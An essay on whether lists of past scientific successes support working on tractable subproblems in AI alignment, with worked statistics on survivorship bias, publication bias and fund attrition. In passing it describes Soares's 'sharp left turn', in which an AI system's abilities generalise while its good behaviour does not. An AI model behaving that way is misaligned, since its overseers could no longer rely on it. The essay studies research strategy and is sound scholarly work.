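# Survivorship and hindsight bias in historical arguments for working on tractable subproblems

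## The streetlight critique and the past successes cited against it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, act as intended. Some researchers train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Others work on interpretability, which means studying a network's internal numbers to find out what it is computing. Still others test models for deception, or look for a mathematical theory of what a goal or an agent is. Nobody yet has a method that people could rely on with a system that outthinks them. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that the field was still working "on easy mode", since the models of the time were not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than their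 overseers.

Anyone who joins the field therefore has to choose what to work on. The target problem (the problem a research programme first said it wanted to solve) is the reliable control of very capable systems, and few people can see how to start on it. There are also many tractable subproblems (smaller or simplified problems on which measurable progress is possible now), and by most accounts they take up most of the field's time. Critics say that most of this work will never add up to a solution. Defenders answer with cases from the history of science and engineering in which work on manageable pieces ended in the solution of a large problem. How much these cases can prove depends a good deal on how people chose them.

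### Looking where the light is

The critique takes its name from a joke that, according to Batista (2025) in *Looking Under the Lamppost (On Problem-Solving)*, was apparently a staple of American newspapers from the 1920s. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. Eventually the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The streetlight critique is that researchers likewise choose problems because they are easy to work on, not because solving them would reach the goal.

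Safety testing is one example. A common way to measure a language model's values is to give it a questionnaire about what it would do in made-up situations. PhilTech Talks' *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* objects that the greater risk comes from agents built on such models, which can carry out the acts in question, and that agents handle these situations very differently from a bare model answering a questionnaire.

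John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, takes it as given in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of the field is streetlighting. Wentworth refers readers who doubt this to other essays and asks how the field got that way.

Wentworth's main answer is a selection model. Alice and Bob are new researchers with similar computer science degrees and funding for a few months. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people would use to check it may have been fooled. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. When the money runs out, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress on it, and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob has some toy results and a feeling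 of progress, so he stays, and funders keep supporting him. Over many repetitions, the field fills with researchers like Bob. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because funders can see whether Bob is making progress on his problem but can hardly tell whether the problem matters.

Wentworth adds, in parentheses, that under this model the easy problems might still be the right ones. That is a larger concession than it looks. The model predicts a field full of tractable work whether or not tractable work is useful. It therefore removes one reason for trusting the field's choice, namely that so many people made it, but it supplies no reason for thinking the choice wrong. (It is also a story about missing cases. Anyone who surveyed the field a few years later would meet Bob and would probably never hear of Alice.)

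Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that a system able to tamper with its sensors can make its own faults undetectable. She briefly wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, perhaps by calling her simplified version useful marginal progress or by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. If someone argues her out of one justification, Wentworth says, she will find another. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways to start, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

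One of the essays to which Wentworth refers doubters is Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published two years earlier, in July 2022. Soares went through the field's proposals one at a time and asked whether each even touched what he considered the hard core of the problem, the part that, according to critics, must be solved for the rest to count as a solution. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of alignment for longer than almost anyone. For him, the hard core was the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would begin to carry over to many new domains while its good behaviour would not, much as humans became intelligent and then invented birth control, which reduced the reproduction that evolution had selected them for.

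Most plans fail this test as Soares applies it. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system pointed at any chosen goal through the turn. He thinks even "make as much diamond as possible" would be out of reach, and truth is harder to define than a lattice of carbon atoms because it depends on what the operators understand and on what counts as manipulating them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had proposed dividing AI into many narrow services, which Soares considers an attempt to bypass the problem. He endorses interpretability but thinks its practitioners are aiming for much lower targets than the one that matters. He credits Wentworth's theory of concepts with addressing the real problem, although the imaginary Wentworth in his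 dialogue admits that he is now mostly working on something else.

Soares called the problem normally hard rather than extraordinarily hard, but he thought very little effort was going into it. He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". A hundred fairly independent programmes, each of which would solve the problem if it met its stated aims, would have cheered him up even if he doubted that any given one would succeed.

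Not all of the people he described accepted the description. One replied that he thought the sharp left turn unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect. Another, who wrote the truthfulness proposal, was willing to take blame for choosing not to work on the hard part, but not for failing to notice it. These replies are a problem for the critique because the streetlight joke depends on everyone knowing where the man dropped his keys, and a large part of the disagreement in alignment is about where the hard part lies.

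*Focus on the Hardest Part First* argues against leaving the hard core of a project until later. If a project needs both A and C, and C turns out to be impossible, all the work on A was wasted, and the danger is greatest when A gives constant, pleasant signs of progress. The essay makes an exception for cases where A helps with C or shows how tractable C is, and nearly every defender of tractable work believes that their case is one of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, adds a reason particular to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He holds that people cannot all retreat to solving only "safe weak problems", and that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. If so, there may be no chance to work on the hard core later.

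The critique has since become harsher. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the practical branch of alignment research not only missed the hard core of the problem but also did engineering that helped the leading companies build more capable systems. But it grants that researchers who expected powerful AI to arrive without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence have so far been right, which bears on how to judge what the hard part of a problem is.

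### The reply from tractability

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that what Wentworth calls streetlighting is an efficient way of prioritising by tractability, and that it does harm only where researchers fail to prioritise by relevance as well. Kwa repeated the point a year later in a review under Wentworth's essay.

Part of the reply is that two of Carol's supposed excuses, adding a simplifying assumption and solving an easier version first, are standard problem-solving techniques that the mathematician George Pólya taught. Kwa says that solving easier versions "has a great track record in complicated engineering", and adds that one does have to solve the hard version eventually. The appeal to history rests on the track-record claim, and Kwa gives no list of examples to support it.

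Kwa also doubts that a person can work on a "core hard problem" at all. The claims that nobody knows what goes on inside a large network and that people cannot tell from a system's output whether the consequences will be good are observations, not research problems like proving Fermat's last theorem or editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. On this view, somebody has to break the hard core into tractable pieces before anyone can make progress on it. Theorists cannot even agree on what the core is. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's view of the problem. Kwa argues that most people's picture of the hard core must therefore be wrong, and that those who cling to theirs may spend years on something irrelevant or doomed. Kwa guesses that this stubbornness has harmed the field about as much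 as streetlighting has.

Kwa's next example is MIRI. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders thought around 2012 that several problems needed solving, and they put much of their effort into decision theory because it was the one they could best hire for. If he is right, the institution most associated with the hard core of the problem also chose its work partly for tractability.

Kwa does not deny that streetlighting happens, but he blames incentives, above all the pressure to publish, whereas Wentworth blames a shortage of skill. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* goes further and treats a terrifying subproblem as a warning sign. Using the example of a start-up that matches parents with daycare, the commenter argues that someone with two manageable problems and a third that is "a scary convoluted mess" should first re-examine what they are trying to accomplish, because the mess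 is rarely both necessary and unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that a childcare company can survive being wrong about whether it needs to solve the hard problem.

### The cases each side cites

Kwa only mentions a record, but others have supplied one. Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, did so in the company's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (April 2022). Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal at the time but still thought the field was making progress, because research advances through ideas that are wrong in useful ways. In the same month, Drexler argued that alignment is an engineering task and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. On that view, it is a mistake to ask which component "solves the hard problem." Other defenders point to the language models themselves.

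Drexler was replying to Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who also drew on history. Ngo had proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who has made an important breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain the key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners need not believe at once that the idea solves the problem, but they should readily see that it is the type of idea that would be a big insight if true. Ngo found no idea in existing alignment proposals powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem.

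| Case | Who cites it | What it is meant to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's | Shimi | A good idea can start out performing worse than the one it replaces |
| Ionic theory and the formulas of simple molecules | Shimi | Several approaches, each catching part of the truth, can combine into an answer |
| Computer science, which grew out of an arid debate on the foundations of mathematics | Shimi | Unpromising work can open a whole field |
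| Computational complexity theory | Shimi | Studying why a problem is hard can get further than waiting for a clean solution |
| Yutaka Taniyama, whose mistakes led towards a conjecture later used to prove Fermat's last theorem | Shimi | Some people's mistakes go "mostly in the right direction" |
| Microsoft's first product, a programming language for a hobbyists' computer | Shimi, after the investor Paul Graham | Great companies nearly all looked feeble at the start |
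| Spaceflight | Drexler | Engineers can solve a hard problem without any special insight |
| Computer hardware, from vacuum tubes to nanoscale chips | Drexler | Many component improvements can add up to a transformation |
| Language models, from early neural networks to Gemini 2.5 | Other defenders | Small steps can reach what seemed impossible a decade earlier |
| Darwin, Malthus, Galileo, Newton, Gödel and Shannon | Ngo | Hard scientific problems usually yield to a compelling insight |
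| Einstein | Both sides | For Ngo, the power of an insight; for Shimi, the value of the failed attempts before it |

Language models are the most recent example and the closest to the subject. ChatGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training. GPT-3 was a much larger GPT-2, and GPT-2 was a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer kept the attention mechanism that researchers had earlier added to recurrent networks (networks that read a text one word at a time) and dropped the recurrent part. No single step looks like a revelation. But these were steps towards more capable AI, and at least one defender who cites them concedes that nobody is likely to stumble on a general method of alignment in the same way. That defender concludes only that if the hard core of the problem needs insights far beyond present reach, researchers have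 to start with the nearest step in some chain, without knowing which chain is the right one.

Ngo and Shimi both cite Einstein, which shows how easily these cases can be made to support different arguments. Ngo treats the relativity of time and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration as the best examples of ideas that anyone can recognise as big. Shimi points to what came before them: Galileo's principle of relativity, the shape of Maxwell's equations, the ether-drag hypothesis and a long run of unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics with electromagnetism. Both descriptions are accurate, but the case supports opposite advice depending on where one starts the story, so it cannot do much to settle which advice to follow.

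Ngo lists counterexamples to his own rule. Alan Turing's imaginary computing machine might reasonably have struck its first readers as a complicated mess, and physicists at first regarded quantisation as a trick to make the equations work. He also acknowledges that alignment may be more of an engineering problem, which would make his rule much weaker.

One commenter on Shimi's essay raised cases that fit neither list. Mathematicians looked for a general formula for fifth-degree equations, using only arithmetic and roots, until others proved that none exists. Gödel similarly ended the hope of a complete and consistent foundation for mathematics. In these cases the best available result was a proof that the target problem had no solution, and a field that assumes its problem is solvable may never look for such a proof.

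### The argument in steps

Nobody in the dispute sets the defenders' historical argument out formally, but it needs something like the following.

1. In the cases on the list, people solved a hard problem after long work on tractable subproblems.
2. While they were doing that work, they had good grounds for thinking that it led towards the solution.
3. So working on tractable subproblems is, in general, a good way to solve hard problems.
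4. Alignment is a hard problem of the same kind.
5. So working on tractable subproblems is a good way to solve alignment.

Survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded because the others have dropped out of view, enters in the move from the cases in premise 1 to the general rule in step 3. Spaceflight is on the list because rockets reached space. A programme that split its problem up just as sensibly but got nowhere after twenty years of publishing would not be listed, and few people would remember it. The list could therefore look the same even if the method usually failed. A commenter on Shimi's essay raised this problem, granting that many great ideas had first looked like garbage but wagering that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too", and asked whether anyone could have told the two apart at the time.

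That question leads to premise 2, which is open to hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge that it was more foreseeable than it was. To a reader who knows about ChatGPT, the steps from recurrent networks onwards look like a path. But the people who took each step had many other options, and the argument depends on how those options looked at the time. The same bias can also affect premise 1, by changing what we take the original problem to have been. The mathematicians who argued over foundations wanted a secure basis for mathematics. They did not get the one that many of them hoped for, and the case counts as a success because computer science, which they had not set out to create, turned out to be so important. Another of Shimi's commenters pointed out that in alignment it is not enough for an idea to be useful for something, because this particular problem has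 to be solved.

A defender can drop premise 2. The modest version of the language-model argument does this, since it holds that most work will not end up in the final chain and that nobody can say in advance which work will. Survivorship bias then becomes a bigger problem than it was, though hindsight bias matters less. If researchers cannot pick the right subproblem, the argument depends on how often a field that tries many of them reaches its goal and how long that takes, and a list of successes doesn't include either figure.

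Premise 4 raises a different difficulty, the choice of reference class, which is the set of past cases whose success rate someone applies to a new case. A surgeon who says that nine operations in ten go well has chosen a reference class, and the figure may change if the surgeon counts only patients over eighty. Drexler puts alignment in a class with rockets and computer chips. Ngo, at least for the hard version of the problem, puts it with evolution and relativity. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first dangerous try, neither class fits well. Rocket engineers, for example, lost many rockets and learned from the wreckage.

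None of this makes the critics' history better evidence than the defenders'. Ngo's list includes only compelling insights that turned out to be true, so it omits any idea that struck everyone as exactly the right type and then proved false. Shimi also objected that an insight tends to look more compelling once the full theory has been worked out, so Darwin's idea may have seemed much less clear to his contemporaries than it does to people who learned it at school.

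## What a list of successes can and cannot show

A defender who cites spaceflight or computer science could be making any of three claims. The possibility claim is that work on tractable subproblems *can* solve a hard problem. The frequency claim is that such work usually succeeds, or at least does so at a respectable rate. The comparative claim is that it succeeds more often than head-on attempts, meaning programmes that work directly on what their members take to be the hard core. Someone deciding how to spend a research budget mostly needs to know whether the comparative claim is true.

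A single genuine case proves that working on a tractable subproblem can succeed. Estimating how often it succeeds requires knowing how many subproblem programmes succeeded and how many failed, and comparing it with head-on attempts requires the same two numbers for those attempts. A list of subproblem successes gives at best one of these four numbers.

People in the dispute move between these claims without saying so. Kwa's remark that solving easier versions has a great track record is a claim of frequency. Shimi, writing for Conjecture, concedes that most of the strange new ideas he wants people to try will be garbage, which sounds like a claim of possibility. But he also predicts that if people do solve alignment, it will not be by waiting for an obviously convincing approach, which is a comparison. The line he borrows from Paul Graham, that practically all great companies looked lame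 at first, is a different kind of claim. It gives the share of successes that looked lame, but an investor would want the share of lame-looking companies that succeed. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, illustrates the same confusion by telling his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, according to a profile for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky 2004).

Readers easily make this mistake. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, drew examples from five companies, each valued at over a billion dollars: Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp. Each company had one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out, so the researchers could show some participants only the graduates and others only the dropouts. Participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed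 dropout, and would win a dollar if that founder had started a billion-dollar company. The graduate was chosen by 87% of participants who had seen graduates, 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples.

All 857 people who saw examples had confirmed that they understood how the researchers picked those examples, yet most still said they were at least fairly confident in their bets. Five true cases are enough to show that something is possible, but participants used them to judge which kind of founder does better, and their judgment depended on which half of the founders they happened to see. Historians and alignment researchers may be more careful than online participants playing for a dollar. But the experiment offered no argument for why education should matter, whereas an essay that cites Copernicus usually includes an argument for its claim.

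### Where the failures drop out

To judge from memory how often research succeeds, a person would have to remember failures about as well as successes. But failed research can get lost at several points before anyone writes an essay about the history of science.

Many failures are never published. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 experiments run between 2002 and 2012 through TESS, an American programme in which social scientists compete to run experiments on a representative sample of the public. TESS archives its studies, and reviewers vet every proposal before the experiment, which made it possible to compare published and unpublished work of similar quality. About 60% of the studies that mostly supported their hypotheses were published, against 20% of those that mostly did not. These null results made up 22% of all the studies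 but less than 10% of the published ones.

Researchers, rather than journal editors, were apparently the main cause. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication. Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had written no paper. Fifteen thought a null result could not be published, even if they found it interesting themselves, and nine had given priority to other projects. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

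A null result in one experiment is a much smaller failure than a stalled programme, which makes progress on its subproblem or theory but does not reach its target problem. A stalled programme may produce papers steadily for twenty years. The TESS figures therefore cannot be applied directly to stalled programmes, though they show that researchers drop failures without being told to. Wentworth's Alice could easily be one of the researchers who never write the paper.

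Programmes also disappear when their money runs out. Investment funds are convenient for studying this because economists can often find out which funds closed and how they had performed. Mutual funds that perform badly tend to shut down or merge into others, and many commercial databases include only those still operating. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that in such a database, past performance can appear to predict future performance when it does not.

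Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely repeated the simulation behind this result. They created 600 imaginary funds with equal skill, some of which took larger risks than others, and removed the worst-performing tenth each year. When they split the 393 funds left after four years into a better and a worse half by one year's results, the better half tended to do better again the following year, despite having no more skill.

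This happens because a risky fund has more very bad years than a cautious one, and a very bad year removes it from the sample. The risky funds that remain are therefore the lucky ones, with higher average returns than the cautious survivors. A fund near the top in one year is more likely to be risky. Since it also survived the next year, it probably did well that year too.

Brown and colleagues thought the effect could be strong enough to explain the existing evidence that good funds stay good. Later work weakened this claim considerably. When Hendricks and colleagues sorted their simulated survivors into eight groups instead of two, the pattern changed to a J shape. The worst group in one year did better in the next than the groups just above it, because it too contained many risky funds. Real funds showed a nearly steady rise from worst to best, so the researchers concluded that some of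 the persistence was real. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, found that if funds close after several bad years instead of one, survivorship bias creates false reversals, in which winners appear to turn into losers. The direction of the error therefore depends on the rule that removes cases. Nobody has stated such a rule for research programmes, and funders probably do not all follow the same one.

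The effect on a plain average is easier to predict. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American funds that operated at some time between 1962 and 1995. The 725 that had disappeared by the end of that period performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised average annual performance by only 0.07% in one-year samples, but by about 1% in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grows because investors and managers seem to judge a fund on several years of returns together, so a return from ten years ago has counted in several judgments the fund had to pass, while last year's has counted in only one. If research works in a similar way, lists of successes that go back to Copernicus should be more biased than lists from the last decade, although in the fund data the bias grows more slowly as the samples get longer.

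Even this census was incomplete. The researchers could find no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source.

Finding the discontinued cases does not fully solve the problem either. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, notes that funds often close after a run of bad luck, so their records make their managers look less skilled than they were. He estimates that this lowers the average measured skill of fund managers by about 1% a year. A research programme that lost its grant after three unlucky years may likewise have been better than its record, so a critic who cites it should not treat that record as a fair sample of what the method could do.

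Business books narrow the sample further by choosing the best of the surviving companies. *Good to Great*, a bestseller of 2001, examined eleven "great" companies and identified seven characteristics they shared. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that people who learn from surviving companies, and from books about the best of them, will come to believe in practices that do no good. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they had not, because they were interested in success. Leaving out failures makes risky practices look better than they are. Suppose that a hundred cautious companies each earn 5% a year, while a hundred bold ones bet everything on a single product, and half of those earn 25% and half lose 15%. The average is 5% in both groups. If the companies that lose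 money close, an observer will see cautious companies earning 5% and bold ones earning 25%.

Science textbooks have a better reason to omit failures, because a chemistry student needs ionic theory and can do without most of the theories that led nowhere. But anyone who relies on a textbook for the history of chemistry won't learn about the theories it leaves out.

Even when failures are recorded, people may not think of them. In *The Failure Gap*, Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues (2026) asked people how often things go wrong in more than thirty areas of life and compared the answers with real statistics. The public knows of one in every three species that go extinct. A blog post about the research, also called *The Failure Gap* (2026), reports that failure occurs about 61% of the time on average, while people's average estimate is about 41%.

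The researchers argue that people underestimate how often things fail because they hear less about failures than about successes. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*, reports that they searched about 2.4 million news articles and found less coverage of failures than their true frequency would warrant. In experiments, people who saw reviews or headlines that played down failure made worse estimates, and accurate information narrowed the gap between estimated and actual failure rates. The gap also shrank or reversed for sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement made the subject easier to discuss. So how much failure is forgotten can vary by field, depending on how freely people talk about what went wrong. The participants were mostly Western and educated, and the questions covered topics such as crime and health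 care, not the history of science.

Finally, the person making the list chooses what to include. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which 17 people succeed and only six of them have some feature. An author could truthfully present five successes, four of them with the feature, even though most of the 17 lack it. In their example, the feature is also more common among failures. Shimi looked for cases in which research advanced through useful mistakes, Ngo looked for cases in which a compelling insight solved the problem, and both found plenty.

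### How forgetting changes a success rate

The combined effect can be calculated. Let *p* be the true success rate of some kind of research programme, *s* the chance that people remember a success, and *f* the chance that they remember a failure. Out of *N* programmes, *pN* succeed, and people remember *psN* of these. The other (1 − *p*)*N* fail, and people remember (1 − *p*)*fN* of them. The success rate among remembered programmes is the remembered successes divided by everything remembered, and *N* cancels out:

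apparent success rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that 5% of programmes succeed (*p* = 0.05), and that people remember 90% of the successes (*s* = 0.9) and 5% of the failures (*f* = 0.05). Of 1,000 programmes, 50 succeed and people remember 45 of them. The other 950 fail and people remember 47 or 48. Successes make up about 49% of the programmes people remember, so the method seems to work about half the time, although its success rate is 5%.

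The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure. The apparent odds equal the true odds multiplied by *s*/*f*, which is how many times more likely people are to remember a success than a failure. In the example, this ratio is 18. A person who forgot nine-tenths of the successes and nine-tenths of the failures would still get the rate right on average, because the ratio would be 1.

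A ratio of 18 to 1 is a severe assumption. In the TESS data, strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published, and the averages in *The Failure Gap* correspond to a ratio of a little over two. But the ratios multiply if a case has to pass through several stages. If successes are 2.6 times as likely as failures to pass each of three stages, they are about 18 times as likely to pass all three.

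| True success rate | Apparent rate if people remember successes 3 times as well | Apparent rate if people remember successes 18 times as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 49% |
| 20% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

With the milder ratio, someone who remembers a method working about half the time should estimate its true success rate at 25%, or at about 5% with the harsher ratio. These figures assume the person tries to recall both successes and failures. A list that deliberately omits failures has an *f* of zero, so the formula gives an apparent success rate of 100% for any true rate above zero.

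### Nine successes against two

A comparison can mislead even if nobody forgets anything. In a hypothetical field, 200 programmes work on tractable subproblems and 20 make head-on attempts. The subproblem programmes reach their target problem 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the head-on attempts. As before, people remember a success with probability 0.9 and a failure with probability 0.05.

| | Subproblem programmes | Head-on attempts |
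|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 200 | 20 |
| Successes | 10 | 2 |
| Successes that people remember | 9 | about 2 (1.8) |
| Failures that people remember | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| True success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Success rate among remembered programmes | 49% | 67% |

A head-on attempt was twice as likely to succeed, but someone who lists the successes will have nine for subproblem work and about two for head-on attempts. Subproblem work will therefore look clearly better. Remembering every success would hardly help, because the true count is ten to two. The list is misleading because ten times as many programmes tried subproblem work, and a list of successes does not include the number of attempts.

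The imbalance in this example is invented, but Wentworth's selection model predicts an imbalance in the same direction. Tractable work could therefore account for most of a field's successes even if it were the worse bet.

Lifchits and colleagues explain when a sample of successes can support a comparison. By Bayes' rule, a method does better than average if it is more common among successes than among all attempts. In the example, subproblem programmes account for ten of the twelve successes, or 83%, but 200 of the 220 attempts, or 91%, so they have done slightly worse than average. The test requires a representative sample of successes and a good idea of how common each method was among all attempts. Lists chosen to make a point are rarely representative, and the dispute over alignment has produced little information on how common each method was.

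Both apparent rates in the bottom row of the table are far too high, but they are in the right order, because people are 18 times as likely to remember a success as a failure for both methods. Someone who collected even a small sample of failures, without favouring either method, could therefore find out which had the better odds. Lifchits and colleagues mention that statisticians already do something similar for rare outcomes, taking many of the successes and a random sample of the failures, then correcting for the unequal sampling.

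### How little ten successes prove

How strongly ten successes support working on tractable subproblems depends on how many programmes they were chosen from.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that subproblem programmes succeed either 5% or 50% of the time, and that someone initially thinks these rates equally likely. The evidence is that a defender looked for ten successes and found them.

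If history contains 1,000 such programmes, people remember about 45 of roughly 50 successes at the 5% rate, and about 450 of roughly 500 at the 50% rate. A defender who wants ten examples will almost certainly find them in either case. Since the evidence is about equally probable under both hypotheses, someone who began at 50:50 should stay very close to 50:50.

With only 200 programmes, the 5% rate leaves about nine remembered successes on average. The chance of finding at least ten is then 41%, compared with practically 100% at the 50% rate. The evidence is therefore about 2.4 times as probable under the higher rate, which raises a person's confidence in that rate from 50% to 71%. With only 20 programmes, ten successes would be overwhelming evidence for the higher rate, because the chance of finding them at the 5% rate is less than one in a hundred million. The same ten cases can therefore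 be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on how many programmes there were, and a reader can't learn that number from the list. The history of science and engineering is long enough that the large pool seems much more likely.

All this assumes that the defender stopped at ten because ten was enough. If they had searched thoroughly and listed every success they could find, the length of the list would be better evidence, but it might not support their case. In a pool of 1,000, ten successes would be far fewer than the 45 expected even at the 5% rate. Shimi's half-dozen examples are clearly not the result of such a search, and he does not present them as one.

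### Failed head-on attempts disappear too

Survivorship bias does not necessarily support the case against working on tractable subproblems, because it can also hide failed attempts at harder problems. A mathematician who spends ten years on the central question of a field without success may leave less of a record than a colleague who spends them on special cases and publishes every year.

Whether the bias favours one side depends on whose failures people forget more thoroughly. In the example with 200 and 20 programmes, suppose people remember 20% of failed head-on attempts instead of 5%, perhaps because the problems were famous. The apparent success rate of head-on attempts falls from 67% to 33%. Subproblem work stays at 49% and looks better, though it is still half as likely to succeed. If people instead remember 20% of the failed subproblem programmes, because these left so many papers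 behind, the apparent success rate of subproblem work falls to 19%, which exaggerates the advantage of head-on attempts.

There are plausible explanations for both possibilities. Denrell's argument about risk adds another, which counts against the critics. If a head-on attempt is an all-or-nothing bet while subproblem work more reliably produces something of modest value, then looking only at survivors will make head-on attempts look better than they are, as it did for the bold companies. The people who staked their careers on one deep idea and were right are among the most famous scientists in history. It is much harder to find out how many others did the same and were wrong.

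### When possibility is enough

The best reply for defenders is to claim only that work on tractable subproblems can solve hard problems. One real example refutes a critic who says it never does, regardless of how the defender found the example or how many failures have been forgotten. The arithmetic above doesn't weaken this reply.

A counterexample is genuine only if the people involved had the target problem in mind and work on the subproblem helped to solve it. Computer science is a doubtful example, since the mathematicians behind it had other goals. Spaceflight is a better one, since early rocket engineers did want to reach space.

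A detailed case can also be useful if it shows how an easier version of a problem helped with the harder one, because a researcher can then ask whether the same thing could happen in alignment. That depends on the details of the case and hardly at all on how many other cases there are.

Showing that work on tractable subproblems can succeed answers the crudest form of the streetlight critique, which dismisses a project merely because it is tractable. But the better-known critics do not claim that such work never succeeds. Wentworth allows that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Soares objected to particular plans, and another field's success with manageable pieces would not require him to change his mind about any of them.

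A list of successes would also be more useful if there were no direct attempts at the hard problem to compare them with. Kwa doubts that anyone can work on a "core hard problem" before breaking it into pieces. If he is right, subproblem work has no rival method, and knowing that it sometimes succeeds may be reason enough to try it. But that defence rests on Kwa's argument about what research is, and the historical cases add little to it. Wentworth would reject the premise, because he says that people with enough technical skill do see ways to start on the hard problems.

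A defender might add that the field needs only one success. If 100 independent programmes each have a 5% chance of solving the problem, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is less than 10%. Subproblem work can succeed in both cases, so anyone relying on a large number of attempts still needs to know how often such work succeeds. They also need the attempts to be independent. If every programme leaves out the same hard part, as Soares fears, a hundred of them may have little more chance of success than one.

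## Stalled programmes that the usual lists leave out

The usual lists cited in defence of tractable work leave out the vortex atom, although capable people spent thirty years on it and proved theorems that are still in use. Three other stalled programmes also made progress on tractable subproblems: AI programs for toy worlds, the search for depression genes, and drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Einstein's unified field theory and the first research agendas in alignment tackled the main problem directly. All six are hand-picked, like Shimi's and Ngo's cases, so they can't show how often either approach fails. But each had a written target, so it is possible to check what happened to it. Each also had contemporaries who might have noticed that the work was advancing without getting closer to the target.

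### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In January 1867 the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed his friend William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a device that blew smoke rings. Thomson had read Hermann von Helmholtz's proof that a ring-shaped whirl in a frictionless fluid lasts for ever, and he realised that if such a fluid filled all space, atoms could be permanent whirls in it. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, describes Thomson's hope of deriving every property of matter from the motion of this one fluid, without the infinitely hard particles that chemists took for granted. Rings linked or knotted in different ways would be different elements, and their vibrations would explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Thomson guessed that a sodium atom was two linked rings, because sodium's spectrum has a double yellow line.

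Nobody could calculate the behaviour of a real substance this way, so physicists solved simpler problems about vortices, of which there were plenty. More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists, most of them trained at Cambridge, worked out the motion of hollow rings, cylinders, spheres and spirals. J. J. Thomson, who was no relation, won a prize for an essay he published in 1883. He calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly round a circle are stable and that seven are not. Applying this to chemistry, he reasoned that if an atom can contain at most six linked rings, no atom should combine with more than six others, and this held for the gaseous compounds then known. But his scheme also implied that a nitrogen atom could form only one bond, which chemists knew to be wrong.

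The programme got no closer to its target. Nobody could convincingly explain how vortex atoms would attract each other by gravity. The engineer Osborne Reynolds pointed out that in J. J. Thomson's version the rings slow down as a gas gets warmer, so sound should travel more slowly in hot gas. In fact it travels faster. Kelvin tried for years to prove that a simple ring is stable and concluded in about 1887 that it isn't. He and J. J. Thomson had both given up the theory by about 1890, and the last attempt to develop it dates from 1898. Kragh calls its end "abandonment by exhaustion". No experiment had clearly refuted the theory.

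Knot theory is the best-known survivor of the vortex atom programme. Tait began classifying knots because he thought they might correspond to the chemical elements, but he did not mention vortex atoms in his second and third papers on knots, from 1884 and 1885. After discovering the electron, J. J. Thomson adapted his vortex stability calculations for a model of the atom made of electrons.

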